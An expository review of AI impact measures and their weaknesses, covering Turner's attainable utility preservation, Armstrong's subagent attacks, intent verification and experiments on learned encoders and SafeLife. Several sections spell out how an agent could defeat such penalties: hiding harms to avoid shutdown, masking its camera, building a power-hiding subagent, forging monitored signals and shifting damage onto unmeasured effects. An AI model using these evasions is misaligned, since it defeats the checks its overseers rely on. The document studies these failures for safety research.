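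Turner also wanted to catch delayed effects. If the plan is to open a door, walk across a room and sit down, the penalty for walking compares two futures. In one, the agent opens the door and then waits for two steps. In the other, it opens the door, walks and then waits for one step. This comparison uses the stepwise-inaction baseline with rollouts. The agent calculates this long-term penalty and an immediate one, and uses the larger.

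The remaining problem is scale, since a raw penalty of 0.003 means nothing by itself. Turner's solution is a reference action that makes a device spend a tiny amount of energy to produce one paperclip. The penalty for this action is the impact unit, and the designer allows the agent a budget of N such units. If U is the utility of the main task, the agent maximises

U − Σ Penalty(a) / (N × impact unit)

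with the sum running over the actions in its plan. U can never exceed 1, so the agent will never choose an action whose scaled penalty is above 1.

#### The paint and the closet

Turner illustrates the calculation with an agent that can do nothing, knock over a bucket of paint, or enter a closet through a one-way door. Its task is to get the floor painted. The calculation uses four equally weighted auxiliary utilities, each worth 1 if its condition holds. At the start, the agent has enough time to satisfy any of them.

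| Auxiliary utility | Attainable after doing nothing | After spilling the paint | After entering the closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor painted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Floor unpainted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent in the closet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent outside the closet | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Spilling the paint changes one value out of four, so the penalty is 1/4. Entering the closet changes two, because the agent can then neither leave nor reach the paint, so the penalty is 1/2. With a budget of one unit and an impact unit of 0.5, the penalties become 1/2 and 1. The agent scores 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 for spilling the paint, −1 for entering the closet and 0 for doing nothing, so it spills the paint and then stops.

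Turner also tested AUP in small grid worlds, including one with a vase and one in which the agent could disable its own off-switch. The auxiliary utilities there rewarded particular arrangements of the board. Shah pointed out that AUP then penalises losing access to states, just as relative reachability does, so it was unsurprising that AUP passed the same tests. AUP also discouraged the agent from disabling the off-switch. But because the agents could see the whole board, the tests provide no evidence about whether a penalty on observations works when observations don't match the state of the world.

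#### Shutdown and disapproval

Attainable utility preservation deters an agent from disabling its off-switch because every utility scores 0 after shutdown. In Turner's worked example, the agent is 95% sure that a person will switch it off. Disabling the switch would raise three attainable utilities from 0 to 1 in 95% of cases, which gives a penalty of 0.95. Dividing by the impact unit of 0.5 gives a scaled penalty of 1.9, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

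Turner hoped to exploit this by having people promise to switch the agent off if they saw it misbehave. Any action they would disapprove of would then alter the chance of shutdown and incur a penalty. But he acknowledged that the agent might still do small harms if it was practically sure that nobody would find out. By hiding a harm, the agent prevents the reaction and avoids the part of the penalty that the reaction would have caused. Turner listed concealment among the known ways to game AUP, along with delaying effects until after the period that the penalty covers and arranging in advance for later events to cancel a penalty.

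### Observational wireheading

In observational wireheading, a scheme Demski described, the agent builds a device that detects which utility the agent is pursuing and controls what the agent observes. The device does not interfere while the agent pursues its main goal, but if the agent were to pursue any auxiliary utility, the device would show it observations that earn exactly the score it could have achieved by doing nothing. Every attainable utility then stays the same, and the agent can pursue its main goal without limit.

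In a variation on the paint example, the four auxiliary utilities depend on the agent's camera picture, while the main task depends on the agent's best estimate of whether the floor is really painted. Before touching the bucket, the agent fits a screen over its camera that can show a clean floor on request. All four auxiliary utilities were already attainable, so fitting the screen incurs no penalty. The agent then spills the paint. It can still get a picture of an unpainted floor from the screen, so the utility that rewards that picture remains attainable. The penalty is again zero, and the agent scores 1 instead of 1/2.

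Here the device hides a loss. To hide a gain in power, it would instead have to restrict the agent. An agent that has taken over a paint factory could do better at thousands of goals, so the device would have to limit the agent to its old score whenever it tried any of them.

This agent predicts its penalty with its own model, whereas the vase robot exploits a fixed instrument that measures the room after the event. The agent's model correctly represents the floor as painted, but that doesn't prevent the cheating, because the agent is predicting its future observations and has arranged for those to be harmless.

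Turner had partly relied on the agent's ability to control its own observations, which also makes this cheating possible. He argued that an agent with more resources would be better able to feed itself whatever observations a utility function rewards, so attainable utility would track power even for meaningless goals. One of the simplest auxiliary utilities he considered scores 1 as long as the agent is switched on, and he described it as measuring the agent's "ability to wirehead a trivial utility function". Observational wireheading breaks the link between attainable utility and power because the agent stays powerful but limits what it could show itself.

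### Armstrong's proof

Stuart Armstrong turned this idea into a proof. In his version the device is a subagent, meaning a second agent that the first one creates. He compares two possible first actions. One, which can be called *null*, is a separate action that has no more effect than ∅, like pressing a disconnected button. The other, *sub*, creates the subagent. The argument assumes the following:

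- *Null* has exactly the same effects as ∅ on every turn, and so does *sub* on every turn except the first.
- If the agent chooses *sub* on the first turn, the subagent works out what the agent would have observed if it had chosen ∅, and supplies exactly those observations whatever the agent does next.
- The subagent otherwise maximises the main utility U, with as much power as it can get.
- The impact unit is 1, which only simplifies the arithmetic.

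So the agent's future observations have the same probabilities after ∅, *null* and *sub*. The three histories differ only in the name of the first action.

Let σ be the map that swaps the names *sub* and *null* when either is the first action in a history, and leaves all other histories unchanged. Applying σ twice restores the original history. For every utility u, let σ(u) be the utility that gives each history h the value u gives σ(h). For example, if u rewards choosing *sub* and then seeing a blue light, σ(u) rewards choosing *null* and then seeing a blue light.

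Because the observations are equally likely either way, the twin can do exactly as well after *null* as u can after *sub*. The swap doesn't affect histories that begin with ∅, so u and its twin also do equally well after doing nothing:

Q(σ(u), *null*) = Q(u, *sub*)

Q(σ(u), ∅) = Q(u, ∅)

Subtracting one line from the other shows that the change in u caused by *sub* is the same size as the change in σ(u) caused by *null*. So every term in the penalty for *sub* has a matching term in the penalty for *null*.

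The matching terms also have nearly the same weight. A program for σ(u) is just the program for u with a short instruction to swap two names, so the lengths of the two programs are close. Adding up all the terms gives

Penalty(*sub*) ≈ Penalty(*null*)

On later turns, the penalty for any action the agent takes is also about the same after creating an almost unlimited subagent as it would be after pressing a disconnected button.

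Armstrong's proof does not show that the penalty for either *sub* or *null* is small. Some auxiliary utilities are based on estimates of what is happening in the world, and these change enormously when the agent chooses *sub*. Each has a counterpart that scores *null* as if it had created the subagent, so *null* is penalised equally for a change that did not happen. Turner had anticipated that some strange utilities would penalise every action other than ∅, and expected the impact unit to correct for this, since the reference action would incur the same kind of penalty. If that correction lets the agent press a disconnected button, it also lets the agent create the subagent.

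The result is compatible with Turner's earlier theorem that an agent cannot change its attainable score for U without changing at least one other attainable utility. The theorem guarantees that *sub* incurs some penalty, but not that the penalty is any larger than the one for a harmless action.

#### Which assumptions matter most?

It is reasonable to assume that *null* exists, because almost any robot can make some movement that accomplishes nothing. The approximation is a little less secure, because if the instruction to swap the names adds c bits to a program, one penalty could be up to 2^c times as large as the other. Ten bits would allow a factor of about 1,000. Armstrong treats the difference as negligible, which is reasonable only if the swap takes very few bits to describe or both penalties are well below the budget.

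Attainable utility depends on everything the agent could do, so the subagent must imitate the right observations for every possible sequence of actions, including ones the agent will never take. For example, if the agent could expose the deception by drilling through a wall, some utilities would become easier or harder to attain, and the penalty would rise. A nearly perfect imitation would still keep most of the benefit, because small differences in the observations change most scores only slightly.

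Armstrong also assumes the agent can create the subagent in a single turn. A real agent would have to buy parts, write programs and test them, and his proof doesn't cover that period, when the agent's abilities might visibly grow before the device was ready to mask them.

The most important assumption is that U is the agent's best guess about the world, such as how many paperclips exist. Armstrong calls this "a slight cheat", since Turner's utilities are functions of actions and observations, not of the world. If U depended only on what the agent sees, the subagent's work would not raise U, because the agent sees the same things as before. But the agent knows what *sub* does, so its guess goes up as soon as it chooses that action, even though it never sees the paperclips.

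Defining the main goal in terms of the world is natural, and Turner's framework permits it, but the designer must already have specified something in the world that the agent should care about. The cheat works because the main goal refers to the world, while the penalty gives equal weight to sensible estimates of the world and to their nonsensical twins. Armstrong's own fix is to drop the twins and penalise changes in a chosen set of important quantities. He noted that this brings back his earlier list of world variables.

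Armstrong found that AUP can also overestimate an impact. In his example, an action switches on a scrambler that permutes the agent's later actions in a way the agent can predict. The agent can still do everything it could before by choosing different actions, but the penalty is huge because the no-op action ∅ no longer produces inaction in the outside world. Turner replied that the penalty was correct, since the agent had damaged its ability to do nothing. Armstrong accepted that the overestimate would not cause bad behaviour, but he thought it showed that AUP measures something slightly different from what its designer intended.

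### Intent verification

Turner had already proposed a reply to observational wireheading called "intent verification", which checks whether each action helps the main goal. An agent that wants paperclips has no reason to build a device that manipulates its own observations, except to lower its penalty. The agent therefore calculates how much U it could attain by the end of its operating period after taking the action and after doing nothing. If the figure for the action is not strictly higher, the action incurs a penalty of 1.01, which is just enough to rule it out because U cannot exceed 1.

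The check assumes that actions are small, such as individual movements. A single action like "go to the shop" could conceal many steps with different purposes. For such coarse actions, Turner suggested a stricter rule, under which the agent may only do nothing or take the best available action for U. The agent would follow the optimal plan until it became too impactful, then stop. The rule would exclude building a subagent that also has to manage observations, because that is less efficient than taking over the world. The ordinary penalty would exclude taking over the world.

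Armstrong objected that the check cannot distinguish the cheat from honest restraint. Any plan with limited impact falls short of the best plan for U, so he argued that it must contain steps that reduce U if we look at it in enough detail. An example is the extra care a coffee-making robot takes to avoid crushing a baby. A check that forbids all such steps would also forbid the careful plan.

Turner answered that some actions are worse than the optimal one but better than doing nothing. Making one paperclip is better than making none, and a robot that crushes a baby may be switched off before it makes any coffee. The check compares each action with doing nothing, not with the optimal plan.

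Armstrong still objected that if avoiding the baby prevents a shutdown, then avoiding it is part of the optimal plan and not an example of restraint. He imagined a paperclip machine that prompts the agent for the number of paperclips to make and, when the agent enters 1, prompts it to confirm that it doesn't want more. Confirming is clearly suboptimal for an agent that wants paperclips, and he saw no principled difference between confirming and agreeing to let the machine wirehead the agent.

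Armstrong is right about this example if the rule is applied as Turner wrote it. The check compares how much U the agent could still attain after acting with how much it could attain after doing nothing. If confirming closes the order for good, the agent gives up all the paperclips it might have ordered later, whereas doing nothing keeps them available. The check therefore forbids the agent from settling for one paperclip, even though a low-impact agent should do that. Turner's answer works when delay reduces the U the agent can attain, because making a paperclip now then leaves the agent with more than it could have had after an idle step.

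Another commenter argued that the check would make the agent delay. In a predictable world where the agent can carry out its plan at any time, starting now doesn't increase the U it can attain, because it could also start later. The agent would therefore wait until the last possible moment. Turner agreed but said he did not expect such situations to be common.

Turner conceded that intent verification might be too strict and that it was unclear how many useful plans it would permit, but he maintained that nobody had found a way around it. A check that stops cheating by blocking most moderate plans is still of little use. The two agreed to continue the discussion in a call, and the public exchange ended without a rule that both accepted.

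### Penalising gains in the agent's own goal

About a year after the 2018 proposal, Turner wrote that it had not communicated the key insights well. He now thought the main danger was that agents would seek power to achieve their goals, and he was unsure whether any equation captured exactly what he wanted to penalise. In a comment on *Appendix*, a post about how a subagent could become powerful, he called the gap between an agent's measured and actual power "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement".

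His next proposal, in 2020, removed the auxiliary utilities altogether. An agent can cheat on them because it can become better at its main goal while appearing no better at the others. Turner reasoned that it could not do this if the penalty tracked the main goal itself. Let R be the reward for the task, and let V be the most R that the agent could collect from a given point onwards. The penalty became

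λ × max(V after a − V after ∅, 0) / (V now − Q(R, ∅))

The penalty's numerator is the increase in future reward that the agent could attain by acting instead of doing nothing. Turner no longer penalised decreases, because a cautious agent should be free to pass up opportunities. The denominator is what the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step, so that the penalty does not fade as a powerful agent's scores approach their maximum.

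Armstrong found that a subagent could defeat this version too. Once the subagent exists, the agent can do nothing. The penalty compares the agent's action with doing nothing, so it is zero on every later turn, however much the subagent does. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* analyses such cases using a small grid with a one-way door and a red button. In this example, the penalty depends on how hard it would be for the agent to earn a reward that any robot can trigger by moving onto the button.

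The agent still has to build the subagent without incurring a penalty, and Armstrong adapted a method for this found by a commenter called Ofer. Suppose the work takes ten turns. The agent designs the subagent so that, if finished on the tenth turn, it restrains the agent for one turn before maximising R. If the agent pauses once and finishes on the eleventh turn, the subagent starts maximising R immediately. Working and pausing lead to the same expected reward, so no building step increases attainable reward relative to doing nothing, and the numerator stays at zero. This fills the gap that the single-turn assumption left in the earlier proof, at least for the version that uses only the agent's own reward.

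Armstrong thought the underlying problem was that an agent can restrict its own future actions and so lower its measured ability. The subagent is only the clearest example. Turner said he basically agreed and wondered whether some design would remove the incentive.

Armstrong concluded that subagents let an agent become more powerful than AUP's penalty is meant to allow, but not weaker, and he was surprised that AUP still limited losses of power. An agent can restrict itself while its subagent stays free, but it can't make itself able to do something that neither of them can do. This protection depends on auxiliary utilities that score real events, such as a robot reaching a button. If they score camera images instead, as in the variation on the paint example, the agent can also hide a loss of power.

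Krakovna had different objections to the 2020 proposal. She expected that an agent whose reward and penalty both depend on R would either do nothing or simply maximise R, depending on λ. Turner had tested the equation only on the off-switch grid world. Krakovna also argued that the equation could not prevent ordinary side effects even in principle. Suppose an AI in a laboratory earns reward for designing new viruses. Reading a biology textbook makes it better at the job, so it is penalised. Accidentally releasing a virus that kills most people may not make it any better at designing viruses, in which case it would receive no penalty.

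Turner replied that he was concerned with superintelligent systems, and that he saw seeking power as their main danger. He agreed that his equations did not work as well as he would like, but still thought they closed some loopholes. Krakovna doubted that power was the main route to catastrophe, since pandemics and accidental nuclear wars don't require anyone to take over the world.

In October 2024 Turner, who had moved on to other research, wrote that work on low impact had not yet mattered for advanced AI. He now considered it a mistake to treat a reward function as the goal that a trained agent pursues, which both his proposals and Armstrong's attacks had done. The worry that a cleaning robot would break vases to save time seemed quaint to him because language models already understand what people mean by a clean room. He thought AUP might one day help language-model agents check with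 people before taking drastic actions, though asking the agents to check might be enough.

Those doubts concern whether trained systems will search for such loopholes. Armstrong's attacks still work against an agent that does search for the highest score, despite Turner's replies. Turner was right that a measure over world states needs an inventory and a way to compare states. Attainable utility preservation avoids needing either, but its penalty depends on observations that a capable agent can control. Replacing the auxiliary utilities with the agent's own reward leaves the penalty dependent on abilities that the agent can choose to restrict.

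## What happens to effects that the measure does not represent?

Displacement, in which the damage falls on things the measure does not represent, does not require the control over observations that Armstrong's subagent has. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant, earns reward in proportion to the plant's output and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions are equally productive, but one releases 100 kg of oxygen and the other 10 kg of poison. The AI chooses the reaction that releases poison because it incurs a tenth of the penalty. Raising the weight on the penalty strengthens that preference, until the weight is high enough that the AI shuts the plant down.

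### Twenty billion questions

One response is to represent so many things that the agent has nowhere to move the damage. Armstrong and Levinstein intended their long list of unrelated variables to do this, and they call the method "twenty billion questions". The world vector V_w lists the values that the variables take in a possible world w. Two worlds with the same vector belong to the same cell and count as equivalent. The cells are necessary because no world that contains a running AI is exactly like a world in which the AI stayed off. With X again standing for the event that the AI comes on, the impact is

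R = the maximum over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

The designer has to leave out quantities that are too closely tied to X. For example, the AI's own electricity consumption would always reveal that it was on, whereas a whole county's consumption might not.

Armstrong and Levinstein picture the variables as the walls of a box in a space with billions of dimensions. The box surrounds the point where the AI stays off, and they hope that everything inside is safe. A harmful plan has to satisfy all the constraints at once, so they expect such plans to become much harder to find as the number of variables grows. They concede that an AI that had already taken over the world could set the variables to any values. The measure therefore has to stop the AI before it takes over.

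However, the formula, taken literally, does not create this box. Suppose the vector consists of 1,000 independent coin tosses, so each cell has a probability of 2^−1000 when the AI is off. If the AI then fixes 900 of the coins, the most likely cells have a probability of 2^−100, and the penalty R is less than 10^−30 even though the AI controls nine tenths of the represented world. Each extra variable that the AI leaves alone halves the penalty.

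Comparing the variables one at a time would match the picture better. R would then be the largest shift in the probability of any single variable's value, and fixing even one coin would make R 0.5. But a maximum misses harm spread thinly across many variables. Suppose the vector records whether each of a million people survives, and the AI releases a toxin that will kill 1,000 of them at random. Each person's chance of dying rises by only 0.001, so R is 0.001. Adding up the shifts would give 1,000, and a separate variable for total deaths would also show the change. Armstrong and Levinstein allow that "softer" versions of their formula could work.

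#### The signal on the wire

Armstrong and Levinstein did not want designers to have to define every variable precisely. They suggested that the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange could be defined as the output on a particular wire. In a world without the exchange, that wire might carry noise or nothing, but its output would still sort worlds into cells.

Under this definition, the AI can control the wire instead of protecting the exchange. If its plan will ruin the exchange, it can connect the wire to a device that emits plausible closing numbers. This forgery is easier in one respect than the vase robot's photograph, which had to match a particular picture. The formula compares only probabilities, so the AI doesn't need to know where the market would have closed. If the measure compares variables one at a time, a random number from the right distribution is enough. If it compares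 whole vectors, the forged numbers must also correlate correctly with other variables, such as the price of copper, but an AI that can model markets could probably manage that.

Elsewhere in the paper, Armstrong and Levinstein warn against this kind of definition. They write that the AI's method of estimating probabilities should not be "the output of that box over there". Their reason, that a box can always be physically modified, also applies to a wire.

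The measure's best defence against forged signals is the number of variables it includes. To forge a signal in Shanghai, someone has to travel there, buy equipment and get into a building, which may disturb other variables on the list. But the AI has to forge only the signals that its plan would otherwise change. If a plan affects 50 variables out of a billion, the other 999,999,950 make the forgery harder only if forging disturbs them. The long list therefore protects better against a plan to reorganise the planet than against a small plan that does serious local harm.

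### What optimisation does to the things left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that an incomplete objective can do unlimited damage under certain conditions. In their model, L attributes describe everything a person values about the world, and a robot pursues a proxy objective that mentions only J of them, where J is less than L. The model makes these assumptions:

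- The person's utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- A continuous function C, which also rises with every attribute, sets a limit on resources. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0.
- The proxy is continuous, rises with each attribute it mentions and ignores the rest.
- Each attribute has a lower bound.
- The robot keeps changing the world until the proxy reaches its highest possible value, or keeps growing if it has no highest value.

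Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lower bound. If a missing attribute were above its lower bound, the robot could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

This is harmless if the lower bounds are mild. The second theorem gives a condition under which it is harmful. For any level of utility u, the possible states in which the person gets at least u must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. If this holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings the person's utility to u or below, however low u is, provided that some missing attribute can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary. If it fails,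 a robot can optimise some incomplete proxy while repeatedly bringing the person's utility back above a fixed level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends videos or posts. The person values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and U is the sum of the four. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose the attributes start at 2, 4, 6 and 6, for a utility of 18, and none can fall below zero. A robot whose proxy includes only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to zero. The proxy rises from 6 to about 14.1, but utility falls to about 14.1. An even split among the four attributes would have given a utility of 20.

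#### How far the theorem applies to penalties

The proof of the first theorem still works for an impact penalty, although the penalty does not quite fit the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires the proxy to rise with every attribute it includes, whereas a penalty on change is smallest at the baseline and grows in both directions. Suppose the robot's score rises with a task attribute, penalises changes to a second group of attributes and omits a third group. If an omitted attribute is above its lower bound, the robot can reduce it and put the freed resources into the task without changing the penalised attributes. No weight on the penalty can prevent this, because the penalty stays the same.

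A penalty that leaves out some effects can be worse than no penalty. Suppose 30 units of resources are split equally among a task, a vase and a floor, and the robot needs 5 more units for the task. Without a penalty, it has no reason to prefer one source to the other and may take some units from each. If the designer penalises only changes to the vase, the robot takes all 5 from the floor. People who care more about the floor than the vase would have been better off without the penalty.

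Real tasks may not meet the theorem's assumptions. A robot that earns 10 points for delivering a box, and nothing for doing more, has no use for extra resources once the box arrives. It damages the things its measure omits only when that makes the delivery easier. An upper bound on the task reward does not guarantee this, because a robot whose reward keeps rising towards the bound still gains a little from every exchange. In the model, the robot can also convert any attribute into any other, but real robots often cannot. Ruining a distant forest, for example, does not help to move a box. A weak or briefly trained robot may also stop long before it reaches the final state.

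Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell regard their result as support for limiting impact. If the robot keeps every attribute outside the proxy exactly at its starting value, and the proxy is the person's own utility with those attributes held fixed, then every gain in the proxy is an equal gain for the person. But this guarantee requires the robot to hold all the missing attributes constant, which they acknowledge is difficult when the set is large and unknown. If a measure covers only 19 of 20 attributes, the robot can still deplete the twentieth.

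They also show that, under further assumptions, the person can reach the best possible state by repeatedly changing which attributes the proxy mentions while the robot holds the rest constant. The person has to see the true state of the world before each change, so this solution fails if the robot can hide effects.

### States that share a code

No designer can write down billions of variables by hand, but a trained network might supply a description automatically. In *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Echchahed and Castro (2025) describe the usual arrangement. An encoder φ turns an observation o into a short list of numbers φ(o), which can be called its code, and the agent chooses its actions from the code. The simplest penalty on learned representations would be

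R = the distance between φ(o) and φ(o′)

where o′ is the observation the agent would have received under the baseline. If the encoder gives both observations the same code, the agent can move between the two states for free, whatever distance or weight the designer chooses.

Information can also be lost before it reaches the encoder. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) analyses safety filters, which are programs that check an agent's proposed actions and block the dangerous ones. If two states produce the same observation, every encoder gives them the same code, and only a new sensor can distinguish them. If the observations differ but the encoder discards the difference, another encoder could recover it. In both cases, a filter or penalty that uses only the code has to treat the two states alike.

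#### Why a small vase disappears

Many encoders learn by reconstruction. A second network, the decoder, redraws the picture from its code, and training reduces the squared error summed over all the pixels. A vase that covers 4 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 by 64 picture takes up about 0.1% of it.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the vase covers 4 pixels, each differing from the wall behind it by 0.5. Leaving out the vase adds an error of 4 × 0.5² = 1. Suppose also that a faint shadow covers a quarter of the picture, or 1,024 pixels, and darkens each by 0.05. Leaving out the shadow adds 1,024 × 0.05² = 2.56. If the code has room for only one of them, training favours encoding the shadow.

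The code is even more likely to leave out a broken vase, because breakages are rare. Suppose the vase is missing from 1% of the training pictures. The decoder can draw an intact vase every time without any information from the code, and the average error is only 0.01. If the shadow appears in half of the pictures, the decoder's best guess without information is to draw it at half strength every time, which gives an error of 0.64. Recording the shadow therefore reduces the error by about 64 times as much as recording the condition of the vase. A designer who inspects the redrawn pictures will see a vase in them and may wrongly conclude that the code contains it.

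Robotics researchers call a related failure "object vanishing", in which a model's network fails to perceive objects that the agent needs for its task. Okada and Taniguchi (2020), in *Dreaming*, found that this happened often in Dreamer and limited it. Dreamer is a leading method in which an agent learns a model of its surroundings from pictures and plans inside the model. *DreamingV2* (2022) adds that such models are sensitive to shadows and to irrelevant objects they have not seen before. The problem is still current. Li (2026), in *Contrastive World Models*, describes irrelevant information dominating the training of models that reconstruct pixels.

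Okada and Taniguchi addressed this by removing the decoder and training the encoder another way, which gave the best scores on five simulated robot tasks where Dreamer lost objects. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) also works without a decoder and includes tests in which the information needed for the task is easy to miss. But these methods aim to preserve what the task needs, so they may improve the encoder's ability to detect the box without helping it detect the vase.

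Some methods would deliberately leave the vase out of the representation. Echchahed and Castro describe bisimulation, which measures the distance between two states by comparing the rewards they lead to, now and later, and trains the encoder to place states with similar rewards close together. If a robot is rewarded only for moving a box, a room with an intact vase and the same room with a broken one lead to identical rewards, unless the shards get in the way, so the distance between them is zero. This makes the agent harder to distract, but a penalty on changes in the resulting encoding would miss the effects it was meant to prevent.

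#### A block that the code ignored

An encoder can drop an object that isn't small. Mootz and colleagues trained a model to steer a ball through a simulated maze in which a block filled one randomly chosen cell. The encoder received 64-by-64-pixel images that plainly showed the block, along with the ball's position and speed. It learned mainly by predicting the next code, without reconstructing the images.

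The researchers then made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block. The typical distance between the two codes in a pair was 0.000012 times the distance between codes from different pairs. If a penalty used this distance, the penalty for moving the block to another cell would be roughly one eighty-thousandth of the penalty for an ordinary difference between scenes.

Adding safety labels to the model's training helped only a little, raising the relative distance to 0.011. A separate encoder trained only on the safety labels reached 0.88, and a filter based on it gave the right answer for both scenes in 86% of the pairs. This encoder kept information about the block because its labels recorded collisions with the block. To protect other objects, a designer would need labels for damage to each kind of object, which is close to the list of forbidden harms that a general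 penalty was supposed to replace. These results come from one maze and one world model design, so they show that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

### Attainable utility preservation in SafeLife

A very coarse code can still support a useful penalty. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) showed this with a version of attainable utility preservation whose auxiliary utility was a single number from a learned encoder. The experiments used *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley's set of test environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which grid cells come alive, survive or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Wainwright and Eckersley had written that impact measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to environments this large and changeable.

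The agent moves through the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. In three of the tasks it earns reward for building grey patterns in marked areas, and in the fourth for removing red cells. It earns no reward for green patterns, so an ordinary agent has no reason to avoid destroying them.

Turner and colleagues trained the agent in stages. It first acted at random for 100,000 steps, and an encoder learned to compress the resulting pictures into one number. This number became the auxiliary reward. The researchers didn't choose it to say anything about green cells. For the next million steps, a second network learned Q(s, a), an estimate of how much of this reward the agent could collect in the long run after taking action a in state s. The agent then trained on its real task for 3.9 million steps with the reward

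task reward − λ |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|

where λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

The researchers computed the side-effect score from the simulator's record of the green cells, so it did not depend on the encoder. They compared this record with the arrangement that would have developed without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern typically added about 4 to the score. The researchers also tested a simpler penalty on the number of cells that differed from their starting state.

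| Task | Side effects with AUP, compared with no penalty | Task reward with AUP, compared with no penalty | Simple penalty on changed cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, but less reward than AUP |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |
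| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |

The simple penalty was good at reducing side effects where little moved without the agent. When yellow cells kept appearing at random, it penalised changes the agent had not caused, and the agent wandered erratically. Turner and colleagues' penalty worked in all four tasks, though only modestly in the last.

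#### Why one number was enough

A single-number code cannot fully describe a grid full of patterns, so many different grids must share the same code. The penalty still worked because it compared how much auxiliary reward the agent could collect in future, rather than the codes themselves, and this amount can differ between two grids with the same code. For example, destroying a pattern might leave the current code unchanged but prevent the agent from reaching high codes later. A penalty of this kind misses a change only if the change does not affect the total auxiliary reward the agent could collect, or if the second network fails to learn the difference.

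Turner and colleagues hypothesized that destroying patterns lowers the attainable value of a wide range of goals, so a penalty based on almost any single goal will reflect the damage. They also hypothesized that the penalty helped the agent learn its task, which would explain why it sometimes earned more reward than the agent without a penalty. The choice of encoding did matter, because a cruder version of the method, which replaced the encoder with a random weighting of the pixels, cut side effects by 48% in the task with random yellow cells but reduced them little in the others.

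Letting the encoder use up to 64 numbers instead of one usually increased side effects, apparently because the auxiliary reward became harder to learn. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards also gave poor results, which surprised the researchers because extra goals had reduced side effects in their earlier, much smaller tests. A designer therefore cannot count on closing the gaps in a measure by adding more detail.

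#### What the experiments say about evasion

An agent in SafeLife cannot cover a camera or build a subagent, so the experiments do not test sensor tampering. They are more informative about displacement, because the researchers scored damage from the true grid. If the agent had learned to destroy green patterns in ways that the code did not register, the damage score would have risen, but it fell in every task.

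However, between 28% and about 75% of the damage remained. The penalty may have failed to register some of this damage, and the task reward may have outweighed the penalty for other damage. The published scores do not separate these causes. They also cover only green cells, so they would not include any damage that the agent moved to something else on the grid.

The agent probably also searched for gaps less thoroughly than the agent in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, which assumes complete optimisation. Turner and colleagues stopped training the encoder and the Q network before the penalty took effect, so the agent could not influence either of them. Lindner and colleagues point out that an advanced system might benefit from changing its own features to predict better, and the designer would then lose control over how much detail the penalty covers. Turner and colleagues also noted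 that the penalty might miss effects far from the agent, and that nobody had yet evaluated the method in partially observable environments.

### Penalties on learned world models since 2025

Learned models of the world have improved greatly since 2020, but little recent work uses them to penalise side effects. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* comes close. Its agent estimates several value functions for imagined situations, and its penalty is the average of the losses that an action causes across them. Because the penalty excludes gains, it would not discourage the agent from acquiring power. It also excludes harm to anything that no value function depends on.

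Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, train a world model to predict almost exactly the quantity that an impact measure needs. They save a simulator's state, run it forward once with an action and once with a reference action, and teach the model to predict the difference between the two future codes:

Δz = z(action) − z(reference action)

If the reference action is to do nothing, the size of Δz is the agent's impact relative to the stepwise-inaction baseline. Ordinary world models learn only what tends to happen next, so they can confuse what an action caused with what merely happened at the same time. The new training reduced the error in predicted effects on the code by 28.4% in one set of tests, and the error in predicted physical effects by 13.5% in another.

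Resani and Shi aim to improve prediction and do not use Δz as a penalty. Doing so would remove one source of error, because the agent would no longer be penalised for changes it did not cause. It would still miss changes that the encoder drops, because those affect neither future code. Training also requires a simulator that can return to a saved state, which a robot cannot do in a real kitchen. There appears to be no published experiment yet that penalises an agent for Δz and then checks the simulator's true state to see what the agent damaged instead.

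### Air molecules and poisonous gas

A more detailed representation would omit fewer effects, but it would also include many things that nobody cares about. Krakovna's worry about air molecules also applies to other impact measures, because heat and air currents could dominate them too in the real world. Everything an agent does moves air, so if each molecule counts, walking across a room has an enormous impact and breaking a vase on the way adds almost nothing to it.

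An agent that cannot see air molecules treats all their arrangements as the same state, much as people do, so it is not penalised for harmless air currents. But Krakovna added that people also care about some things that are hard to perceive, such as poisonous gas in a room. If the gas is colourless, a camera cannot distinguish it from air, and an agent that relies on the camera could release the gas without a penalty. For this reason, she did not want to limit an agent's perception to what a human can see.

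A safety filter can fail when its observations barely show the quantity it needs to track. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a real robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax overheated. A filter that learned from an ordinary colour camera failed in 85% of its 20 trials, because temperature barely shows in a colour picture. With an infrared camera as well, the filter lifted the pan every time.

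Kim and colleagues also tried using the infrared camera only during training. The model had to predict infrared images from colour ones, and the resulting filter again lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it still could not detect how hot the wax was, so it acted at widely varying temperatures and usually earlier than necessary. The equivalent for an impact measure would be an agent that has learned which actions tend to release gas but cannot detect whether the room contains any.

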